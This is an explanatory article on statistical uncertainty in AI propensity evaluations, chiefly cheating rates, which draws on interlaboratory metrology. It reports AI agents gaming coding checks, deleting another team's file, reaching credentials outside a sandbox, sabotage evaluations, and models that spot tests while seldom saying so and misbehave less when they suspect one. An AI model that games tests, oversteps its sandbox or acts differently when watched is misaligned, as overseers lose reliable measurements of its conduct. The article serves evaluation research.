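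In one of Takeshita and Suzuki's examples, ten laboratories each tested five times for *Listeria*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. Eight detected it every time, and the other two detected it three times out of five. The mean detection rate was 92%, with a repeatability variance of 0.060 and a between-laboratory variance of 0.016, so the laboratories' underlying rates had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Studies in chemical risk assessment are often even smaller, with perhaps five laboratories and three repeats. AI evaluators can run hundreds of rollouts, so they should find it much easier to get enough repeats than enough laboratories.

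*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) cites earlier AI work that used beta-binomial models to estimate, from fewer trials, how likely a system is to succeed at least once in several attempts. In that work the beta distribution describes differences between tasks, but the same mathematics works for differences between laboratories.

### Five laboratories test one agent

Suppose five laboratories each run 200 rollouts of the same coding agent under the same protocol and find 4, 6, 9, 14 and 17 episodes of cheating. (These numbers are invented, and we treat all rollouts as independent for now.) The rates are 2%, 3%, 4.5%, 7% and 8.5%, with a mean of 5%.

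The calculation has three steps:

1. Averaging $p(1-p)$ over the laboratories, with a small correction for sample size, gives a repeatability variance of 0.047 for one rollout. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a typical laboratory's sampling error, about 1.5 percentage points.
2. The standard deviation of the five rates is about 2.7 points. This is the spread that the organiser of the comparison would see.
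3. Subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the five rates leaves the part that chance in the rollouts doesn't explain. Its square root is about 2.2 points, which is the between-laboratory component.

An approximate 95% interval extends two standard deviations each way. A typical laboratory that accounted only for variation among its own rollouts would report ±3.1 points. A more realistic interval, which also allows for the possibility that the laboratory's results are systematically too high or too low, is about ±5.4 points.

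The laboratories with the lowest and highest counts would mislead their readers most. The one that counted 4 episodes would report a rate between 0% and 4%, and the one that counted 17 would report a rate between 4.6% and 12.4%. These intervals don't overlap, although both laboratories tested the same agent and made no arithmetic errors.

An interval of 5% ± 5.4 points extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate. The beta distribution avoids this. Fitted to the example, it has $a$ of about 4.7 and $b$ of about 89, and puts 95% of laboratories' underlying rates between about 1.6% and 10%.

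For a single rollout, the laboratory effect accounts for only about 1% of the reproducibility variance. But averaging over 200 rollouts divides the repeatability variance by 200 without reducing the laboratory effect, which then makes up 68% of the variance in a laboratory's reported rate. If each laboratory ran 2,000 rollouts, the interval that includes the laboratory effect would only shrink from ±5.4 to ±4.6 points. The interval based on one laboratory's own rollouts would shrink to about ±1 point and would be wrong much more often.

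In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated tests whose results depended on the wording of the judge's prompt, the choice of judge model and its temperature, and computed ordinary 95% intervals that ignored all three. The intervals contained the true value only 42% of the time in the smallest tests and 7% of the time in the largest, because more data made them narrower without moving them closer to the true value. Using three prompts and including their differences in the analysis raised coverage to about 55%, and adding three judges raised it to about 85%.

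Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in real data, though for capability tests. They analysed 30,859 rollouts from 22 benchmarks and estimated the reliability of model rankings, on a scale where 1 means that all the relevant variation in scores comes from lasting differences between models. In simplified notation, their formula for the reliability of one benchmark is

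$$\frac{V}{V+T/n+S/k+R/(nk)}$$

where $V$ is the variance between models, $n$ is the number of tasks and $k$ the number of scaffolds. The variance $T$ covers models that happen to suit particular tasks, $S$ covers models that happen to suit particular scaffolds, and $R$ is everything else. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except $S/k$. With the few scaffolds that the benchmarks had used, even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097.

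In the same data, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. If a measurand statement names the scaffold, differences between scaffolds are no longer part of the uncertainty, and a laboratory that uses another scaffold has not followed the method. Evaluators can therefore reduce the laboratory effect by specifying the measurand in more detail, but the result then applies more narrowly.

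### What five laboratories can establish

In the invented example, the laboratories probably differ. If they all had the same underlying rate, a spread this wide would occur only about 1.4% of the time. But with only five laboratories, a 95% interval for the between-laboratory component runs from about 0.5 to 7.7 points, so the estimate of 2.2 is little more than a guess at the order of magnitude. The figure of ±5.4 points is uncertain for the same reason. Replacing the multiplier of 2 with 2.78, the usual multiplier for a standard deviation estimated from five values, widens the interval to about ±7.5 points.

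More rollouts per laboratory would not much improve the estimate of between-laboratory variance. In *Bootstrap-Based Estimation and Inference for Measurement Precision Under ISO 5725*, Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026) simulated comparisons in which the true between-laboratory variance was 0.50. With five laboratories and five repeats in each, the usual estimate of that variance had a standard error of 0.41. Increasing the repeats to 50 reduced the standard error to 0.30. Dividing the same 250 measurements among 50 laboratories, with five repeats in each, reduced it to 0.14.

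They also compared ways of bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. In the design with five laboratories and five repeats, nominal 95% intervals for the reproducibility variance contained the true value only 77% to 88% of the time when results were resampled only within laboratories. The best method that resampled laboratories first, and then the results within each, reached 96% to 97%. An evaluator with rollouts from only one laboratory can't resample laboratories.

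Averaging the five laboratories' results gives a better estimate of the rate. Treating them as five results gives 5% ± 3.4 points, an interval about as wide as a single laboratory would have reported from 200 rollouts, but one that allows for the laboratory effect. Treating the data as 1,000 independent rollouts would give ±1.4 points, which is too narrow.

### Rollouts that share a scenario

Rollouts are rarely independent. Evaluators usually run each scenario several times, and some scenarios tempt an agent far more than others, so ten rollouts of one scenario are less informative than one rollout of each of ten scenarios.

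Statisticians describe this with an intraclass correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if the agent's cheating rate is the same in every scenario, and 1 if the agent either always or never cheats in a given scenario. With $m$ rollouts per scenario, the variance of the overall rate is larger than it would be for independent rollouts by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 10 rollouts per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 200 rollouts carry as much information as 54 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme for a rare behaviour. An agent that never cheated in 17 of 20 scenarios and cheated a third of the time in the other three would have an average rate of 5% and a correlation of about 0.3.

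Rollouts from one laboratory also form a cluster, so the laboratory effect is a clustering effect on a larger scale. In the five-laboratory example, the correlation within a laboratory is only about 0.01, but each laboratory has 200 rollouts, so the design effect is about 3.1.

Clustering could change the interpretation of that example. If each laboratory had written its own 20 scenarios and run each 10 times, its sampling error would be about 3.0 points instead of 1.5. That is more than the observed spread of 2.7, so luck in the choice of scenarios could explain all the disagreement, and the estimated laboratory effect would be zero. If the laboratories had all used the same 20 scenarios, that luck would have affected them equally and could not explain why they disagreed. An organiser who wants to measure the laboratory effect should therefore give every laboratory the same scenarios, although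 the laboratories might then agree closely on a rate that is badly wrong for coding tasks in general.

For the evaluator with 40 scenarios and 25 rollouts of each, a correlation of 0.3 would make the 1,000 rollouts equivalent to 122 independent ones. More rollouts of the same 40 scenarios could never raise that above 133, so almost all further improvement would have to come from new scenarios.

### When the agent never cheats

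If an agent completes 200 independent rollouts without cheating, the highest cheating rate $p$ still reasonably compatible with that result is about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cheating, $(1-p)^{200}$, is about 5%. Three divided by the number of rollouts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The ordinary formula for the sampling error is unsuitable here because it depends on $p(1-p)$, so it gives an error of exactly zero when the observed rate is zero.

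So zero events in 200 independent rollouts are consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.5%, or one cheating episode per 67 tasks. With 20 scenarios and the correlation above, the limit would be roughly 3.5% to 5%, depending on how unevenly the cheating is distributed over scenarios. These limits do not account for the laboratory effect. A laboratory whose scaffold discouraged cheating could observe no cases while another observed several.

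### A fixed set of scenarios or a wider population

Whether the choice of scenarios should count as uncertainty depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish two kinds of accuracy for capability benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

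A cheating rate can have either meaning. Suppose again that the agent cheated in 6% of 1,000 rollouts, spread over 40 scenarios with a correlation of 0.3. The rate for those 40 scenarios is 6% ± 1.3 points, while the rate for the population they came from is 6% ± 4.3 points. The data and the estimate are the same, so a reader who sees only "6%" and an error bar can't tell which rate the evaluator is reporting.

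Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. Evaluators often base intervals on the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In each such pair, one model was better on those questions, but there wasn't enough evidence that it would be better on similar ones.

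The report also used generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. These gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but the narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for instance about how difficulty varies between questions. The method provides ways to check some of these assumptions.

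The regression can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and questions about whether arguments were logically valid. But on the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, and their accuracy varied more from question to question. Similarly, if two agents each cheat 6% of the time, one might cheat nearly every time in a few scenarios and the other occasionally in all of them. An evaluator would need more scenarios to measure the first agent's rate, and could use fewer scenarios with more repeats for the second.

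Generalized accuracy applies only to questions similar to those in the benchmark. The corresponding generalized cheating rate accounts for the choice of scenarios, but not for differences in how another laboratory would use them.

### The uncertainty budget

Metrologists combine all these sources of doubt in an uncertainty budget. The rules come from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), whose main text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by JCGM, a joint committee of international measurement and standards organisations. Calibration laboratories have to comply with the GUM, but testing laboratories have more freedom. Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues (2024) point out in *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* that the laboratories' accreditation body also recognises alternatives for testing laboratories in its guidance.

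Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, explains the procedure. The laboratory first writes the quantity it wants as a function of the quantities it measures or looks up. It gives each of these a standard uncertainty, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation gets this figure from the statistics of repeated measurements, and a Type B evaluation gets it from anything else, such as a calibration certificate, earlier data or expert judgement. The laboratory then multiplies each uncertainty by a sensitivity coefficient, the amount by which the final result changes when that input changes by one unit. If the inputs are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares:

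$$u_c=\sqrt{(c_1u_1)^2+(c_2u_2)^2+\dots+(c_nu_n)^2}$$

Finally, the laboratory multiplies $u_c$ by a coverage factor, usually 2, to get an interval with roughly 95% confidence.

In one of Piano's examples, a length of 50.00 mm has standard uncertainties of 0.015 mm from calibration, 0.010 mm from repeatability and 0.003 mm from the instrument's resolution. They combine to 0.018 mm, and doubling this gives a result of 50.00 ± 0.036 mm. Calibration contributes about two thirds of the variance, so the laboratory would gain more from a better calibration than from further readings.

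For the cheating agent, the function has to correct for the judge model's mistakes. If the judge flags a fraction $q$ of rollouts, catches a fraction $s$ of real cheating and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of honest rollouts, the corrected rate is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the judge flags 6% of the 1,000 rollouts and, as before, catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. The corrected rate is 5.6%. Suppose also that the evaluator estimated the false-alarm rate from 500 honest transcripts and the catch rate from 100 transcripts with cheating, and that the correlation within scenarios is 0.3. The budget for this invented case would be:

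| Source | Standard uncertainty (points) | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 40 scenarios | 2.06 | 1.12 | 2.31 | 88% |
| Randomness between rollouts | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 8% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 0.44 | −1.06 | 0.47 | 4% |
| Judge's catch rate | 3.00 | −0.06 | 0.19 | Under 1% |
| Combined | | | 2.47 | 100% |

Doubling the combined uncertainty gives a result of 5.6% ± 4.9 percentage points. If the evaluator had counted only random variation between independent rollouts, it would have reported 6% ± 1.5 percentage points.

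The judge's catch rate has the largest standard uncertainty in the table but the smallest effect. When cheating is rare, the judge has few cases to miss but many honest rollouts it could wrongly flag. An evaluator with limited money for reviewers should therefore have them check honest transcripts first. If the agent cheated most of the time, the reviewers should start with the cheating transcripts instead.

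Adding squares in this way assumes that the sources are independent. The GUM has additional terms for sources that vary together, and AI evaluators may often need them, because judges can find some scenarios harder than others. Messing measured something close to this by having three judge models each classify 141 safety prompts under five wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats. The judges broadly agreed on how many responses were safe, but not on which ones. Their disagreement about particular items made up 44% of the total variance, compared with less than 5% for the wording. That share rises to 87% if the analysis uses log-odds instead of probabilities, but it was the largest component on both scales.

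Messing calculated that committing to one judge would increase the variance of the result by 55%. Using three judges and three prompts would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost of a single pass. If the judges all make the same mistake, averaging their scores won't remove it.

### The laboratory effect in the budget

The budget above has no row for the laboratory effect. The evaluator could add one as a Type B evaluation, using a figure from an earlier comparison between laboratories. Other fields do this often enough that ISO has a standard for it, *Guidance for the use of repeatability, reproducibility and trueness estimates* (2017). If the 2.2 points from the five-laboratory example applied here, the interval would grow from ±4.9 to ±6.7 points. This assumes that those laboratories all used the same scenarios; otherwise the budget would count scenario choice twice.

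Theory cannot replace such a comparison. The ISO 5725 model includes a term for between-laboratory variance but does not give its value, and the beta-binomial model is equally compatible with perfect agreement between laboratories and almost none.

Experience with similar measurements may not help predict the variation between laboratories either. *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies* (Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a study in which five laboratories put the same doses of nanomaterials into the lungs of rats of the same strain and age, then examined fluid from the lungs. For lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged cells, the between-laboratory variance was 1.35 and the repeatability variance was 0.119. For total protein, they were 0.025 and 0.086. These are variances of logarithms,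 so a typical laboratory's results were high or low by a factor of about 3.2 for the enzyme but only about 1.2 for protein. Both quantities were measured in the same fluid, and no one could have calculated this difference from the repeatability within one laboratory.

A cheating rate might resemble either of them. If the laboratory effect were 1 point, the evaluator's interval would widen only from ±4.9 to ±5.3, so leaving the effect out would matter little. At 5 points the interval would be ±11.2, and a measured rate of 5.6% would show little more than that the agent doesn't cheat in most tasks. An evaluator who reports ±4.9 without comment implicitly assumes that the laboratory effect is zero, and only tests of the same agent by several evaluators could show whether that is reasonable.

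## Experiments within one laboratory: do repeated and varied tests agree?

An evaluator working alone can run the repeatability and robustness experiments of a validation file, though it can't measure the laboratory effect. For repeatability, it repeats its own test to see how much the results scatter. For robustness, it changes one condition at a time to see whether the results shift. AI researchers have published several such experiments, but most measured performance (how well a model does a task) and only some measured propensity. The performance studies help identify sources of variation, but an evaluator can't use them to estimate how much a cheating rate would vary.

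### Running the same test again

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeatability experiment by a Princeton University team that mainly measured performance. The team gave agents built on 15 models the same tasks five times each: 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 customer-service problems from τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero on models that allowed it, so that any remaining variation would come from sources such as rounding errors and server load. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier round that covered 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs.

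An agent's consistency on a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of the five runs in which it succeeds. The score is 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one run differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Average consistency was low for every model, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

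This score would mislead evaluators if they used it for rare behaviours. An agent that cheats at random in 6% of rollouts, whatever the scenario, would score about 0.82 over five runs. It would look consistent because it is nearly always honest, even though no one could predict which rollouts would contain cheating.

Part of the study came closer to measuring propensity. A judge model checked the τ-bench transcripts for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation. The newest models broke the fewest rules. But the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is probably a mistake in most cases, so the violation rate reflects capability as well as propensity.

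Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested whether repeating an evaluation would change its ranking of models. This study also used a performance task, in which eight open model variants had to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. The prompt already marked most of these, so the models mainly had to copy them. Sarkar ran each of 22 prompts two to five times per model and measured the overlap between lists as the number of items in both divided by the number in either. Average overlap ranged from 0.39 for the least consistent model to 0.96 for the most consistent. Every run produced the same items in only 35 of 127 combinations of model and prompt.

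Sarkar then resampled the prompts thousands of times and ranked the models again each time. The model in last place stayed there in 99% of the resamples. The top two each kept their place in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The leader had completed three prompts, compared with 22 for the runner-up. An evaluator with these data could confidently identify the worst model but not the best.

Sarkar measured some combinations in more than one round, and the results also depended on an undocumented choice of which round's measurements to keep. Keeping the earliest round instead of the one with the largest budget changed the scores of four of the eight models and cut the share of perfectly consistent combinations from 27.6% to 20.5%. Both rules are defensible, so a laboratory would need to write one into its method before seeing the data.

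Nobody can now repeat the full experiment, because the provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks of the measurements. A water laboratory can keep part of a sample and test it again next year, but an evaluator of a hosted model can keep only the transcripts. These are enough to recheck the judge but not to retest the model.

### Changing the scaffold

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested three models under four scaffolds that differed only in their standing instructions. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under each set of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Two trained coders, who did not know which instructions the model had received, scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user to check it. Helping the user to check an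 answer is a behaviour rather than a skill, so the study is about propensity, though a desirable one.

The table gives the average scores for the 12 prompts that left out information the model needed.

| Standing instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask clarifying questions first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
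| Help the user check the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

As expected, Claude helped users check its answers when instructed to. But the same instructions made no difference to GPT-4o's average, and Llama scored highest without them. With 12 answers per cell and one run per prompt, only Claude's increase is large enough to be convincing, and Llama's differences could well be chance.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 60,112 scored responses from six models. Its four benchmarks measure rough proxies for propensity: social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The second had another copy of the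 model criticise the draft answer. The third, map-reduce, split the question into parts, sent each to a separate model call, and combined the answers.

Averaged over models and benchmarks, the step-by-step and critic scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split up a question. This probably explains the larger decrease, because the model was no longer answering the same question in the separate calls.

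Individual models differed far more than these averages suggest. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. That 0.5% includes the 7.3-point drop, and like the laboratory effect, the scaffold effect can still matter a great deal when an evaluator averages thousands of responses. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, too wide to tell whether the score is useless or very good.

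Claude Opus 4.6 was also the main tool for building the test software, which could have favoured it. Excluding the model reduced the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built with a different model's help.

Results on performance also depend on the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across scaffolds. Agreement, again on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks. The lower estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

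A scaffold can raise one model's rate and lower another's, so an evaluator cannot measure the shift once and correct for it in every model. Evaluators may therefore learn little about this year's agent from a robustness experiment on last year's. They may have to validate their method again for each new model, as chemists do for a new sample matrix, such as seawater.

### Changing the question

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in two formats, multiple-choice and open-ended. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% with multiple-choice questions and 53.3% with open-ended ones. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions but Claude Opus 4.6 on open-ended ones. On social bias, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% with multiple-choice questions to 99.2% with open-ended ones. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a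 judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the difference in scoring may explain part of each gap.

The same experiment included a scaffold that gave every call the whole question. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers passed with the scaffold, and the same number passed without it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) summarises Gringras's findings as showing that scaffolds have small effects when the format is constant. That is fair for averages, but it wouldn't be safe to assume for a particular model.

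The language of a test can also affect its results. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven other languages. Eleven models responded, and a judge model scored the responses from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). These scores measure a propensity to express certain views, which may differ from a propensity to act on them. Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 varied the most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Mistranslation might explain some of these differences, because the team machine-translated both the scenarios and the answers that the judge scored. However, checks found that most translations preserved the meaning well.

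The judge in that study seems to have been about as reliable as the people who checked it. Two people who scored the same 100 responses gave the same score only 56% of the time, but their scores were within one point 95% of the time. The judge differed from either of them by two points or more on four responses.

Rabanser and colleagues also rephrased each of their tasks in five ways without changing the meaning. Some models' success rates fell noticeably, while others' hardly changed. Most models handled simulated tool failures and changes to data formats well. An evaluator who can test only a few factors should therefore probably include the wording of the task, even though broken tools look like a more serious disturbance.

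### Evaluation awareness as interference

In chemistry, an interference is something in a sample, other than the substance being measured, that changes the reading. Phosphate, for example, can make a flame instrument's calcium reading too low. Measuring the same sample again doesn't help, because the phosphate lowers every reading.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can act in the same way, and AI researchers have checked for it much as chemists check selectivity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk from the evaluator Apollo Research, reports that covert misbehaviour becomes more common when researchers remove a model's awareness of being evaluated, and less common when they add it. If an agent recognises a test, the measured cheating rate is therefore likely to be too low.

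The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tried to make its evaluations harder to recognise as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models tend to sabotage AI safety research. Its scaffold imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working inside Anthropic. Another model simulates the user and the output of the agent's tools.

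To check the scaffold's realism, the team showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one from the institute's everyday use of Claude Code and one from the scaffold, and asked which was the evaluation. When the scaffold ran ordinary tasks based on that everyday use, most of the models did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time. When it ran the sabotage scenarios, the models could distinguish the two, and their reasoning often included the observation that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

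So the scaffold no longer revealed that this was a test, but the tasks did, and more realistic tool output won't fix that. Souly and colleagues point out that an agent might be just as suspicious of such a task in real use, in which case the test could still be representative. That defence works for rare, dramatic situations such as sabotage at an AI company, but it's weaker for a cheating test, which is supposed to represent everyday coding.

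The team found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models it tested. The judge model flagged a small share of the transcripts, but every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm, the same problem that arises with blank rollouts.

Measuring whether a model is aware of being tested is itself difficult. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without a reasoning step and 17.1% with one, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model playing the user can rewind the conversation and try again when the agent shows suspicion, so these figures are averages over all branches. Counting only the final branch gives lower figures.

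A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These tests used different scenarios and ways of counting, so the figures don't form a trend, but 96% leaves very few runs in which the model shows no suspicion.

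Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of rollouts when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of the evaluator's rollouts. The evaluator will measure a cheating rate of about 1.4% and get much the same result each time it repeats the test. In an office where the agent is rarely suspicious, the rate will be close to 10%. If the evaluator analysed only the rollouts without suspicion, it would have about 40 out of 1,000, with perhaps four cases of cheating, and it couldn't be sure that the agent was unsuspecting in all 40.

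### When precision matters

Some differences are too large for any of this to change the ranking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, publishes cheating rates for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than rewriting automatic checks. For example, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

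InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the laboratory effect on each model's rate were independent of the effect on the other's and had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, more than twice the figure in the invented five-laboratory example, the difference between the two rates would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The gap of 62 points would be almost nine times that, so another competent laboratory would almost certainly put these two models in the same order.

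The order at the top of the table is less certain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 4.1%. Because the 25 scenarios are weighted equally, an agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 0.8%. If it always cheated in that scenario and almost never in the others, its rate would be about 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, and a laboratory using a different set of scenarios might find the opposite order.

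*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the claim that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. This is clearly true when they are compared with Grok 4.7, whose rate is 50.9%. The case is weaker for the Claude models when they are compared with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, whose rate is 8.0%, because the Claude rate is about half as high but only four points lower.

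Some published differences are too small to interpret. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that the model was supposed to stay inside. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5. A sample of 100 independent runs of each model would be enough to show that Mythos 5.2 did better than Mythos 5. But with 1,000 runs each, the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, four times the difference itself. The difference would reach two standard errors only with about 62,000 independent runs of each model.

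More runs wouldn't settle the comparison. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and this interference may have lowered its rate more than Opus 5.5's. Unless the uncertainty estimate accounts for this, an evaluator can't say which model is better behaved.

### Errors that repeat

Repeating a test measures its precision but not its bias, so a laboratory that makes the same mistake every time may still get results that agree with each other.

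A monitor that misses one kind of cheating will miss it in every batch of transcripts. UK AISI warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its cheating monitor may miss cases and that readers should treat the reported rates as lower bounds. NIST likewise describes its counts of cheating as detections by its current tool, not as an absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

The test items and the scoring can be wrong too. Gringras registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, then realised that they were factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular mechanism. Running them again would have produced a steady "sycophancy rate" that did not measure sycophancy. In another part of the project, a bug in the scoring code created a false gap of 48 percentage points, which Gringras found by reading the raw responses next to their scores. For the Princeton study, Rabanser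 and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. People outside the team also spotted a mistake in an early version of the study's consistency formula.

Robustness experiments catch such errors only if the laboratory happens to vary the faulty part. One DeepSeek model failed in all 27 of Sarkar's logged attempts, and Sarkar at first concluded that it was inaccessible. The more likely cause was Sarkar's software, which stopped waiting for a reply after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. The provider has since retired the model, so no one can confirm this. A second laboratory that wrote its own software might well have noticed the problem at the time, but one that used Sarkar's would probably have recorded the same failures.

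## Joint tests by several institutes: do different evaluators agree?

The first joint test by government AI institutes uncovered a software problem of this kind. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. On one benchmark, Singapore's score was five to seven points below the other two until the teams compared their code.

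The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, has published three joint testing exercises. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The exercises are the closest thing AI evaluators have to interlaboratory comparisons, although the network's members mainly wanted to learn how to test together and did not set out to estimate a laboratory effect.

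### Three institutes test one model

The institutes used two benchmarks that allow a comparison. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, measures capability. SQuAD2.0 is a set of questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. The institutes used it to measure the model's tendency to hallucinate, or invent a plausible answer. Its F1 score measures how well the model's answers match the reference answers. The table gives the results from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* and adds the standard deviation of the three scores.

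| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
| Standard deviation | 3.4, later 0.9 | 4.7 | |

The ± figures are about the size of one standard error given the number of questions in each benchmark, so they seem to cover only luck in the choice of questions. Singapore gave no margin of error. Before the debugging, the spread between institutes was about six times the stated errors on GSM8K and more than ten times on SQuAD2.0. Such luck can't explain much of this spread, because all three institutes used the same questions.

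The GSM8K gap came from the software around the model. The institutes had different rules for extracting the final answer from the model's output, and different limits on how long its reasoning could be. If the software cuts an answer off or fails to find it, the answer counts as wrong. Singapore's first run marked 10.1% of answers wrong, and its corrected run marked 3.8% wrong. A similar fault in a cheating test could raise the measured rate from 4% to 10%.

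After the correction, the results from Singapore and the United States were 0.2 points apart, while the United Kingdom's was about 1.5 points lower. All three had shown the model eight worked examples before each question, but only Singapore and the United States had used the same eight, which may explain the remaining difference.

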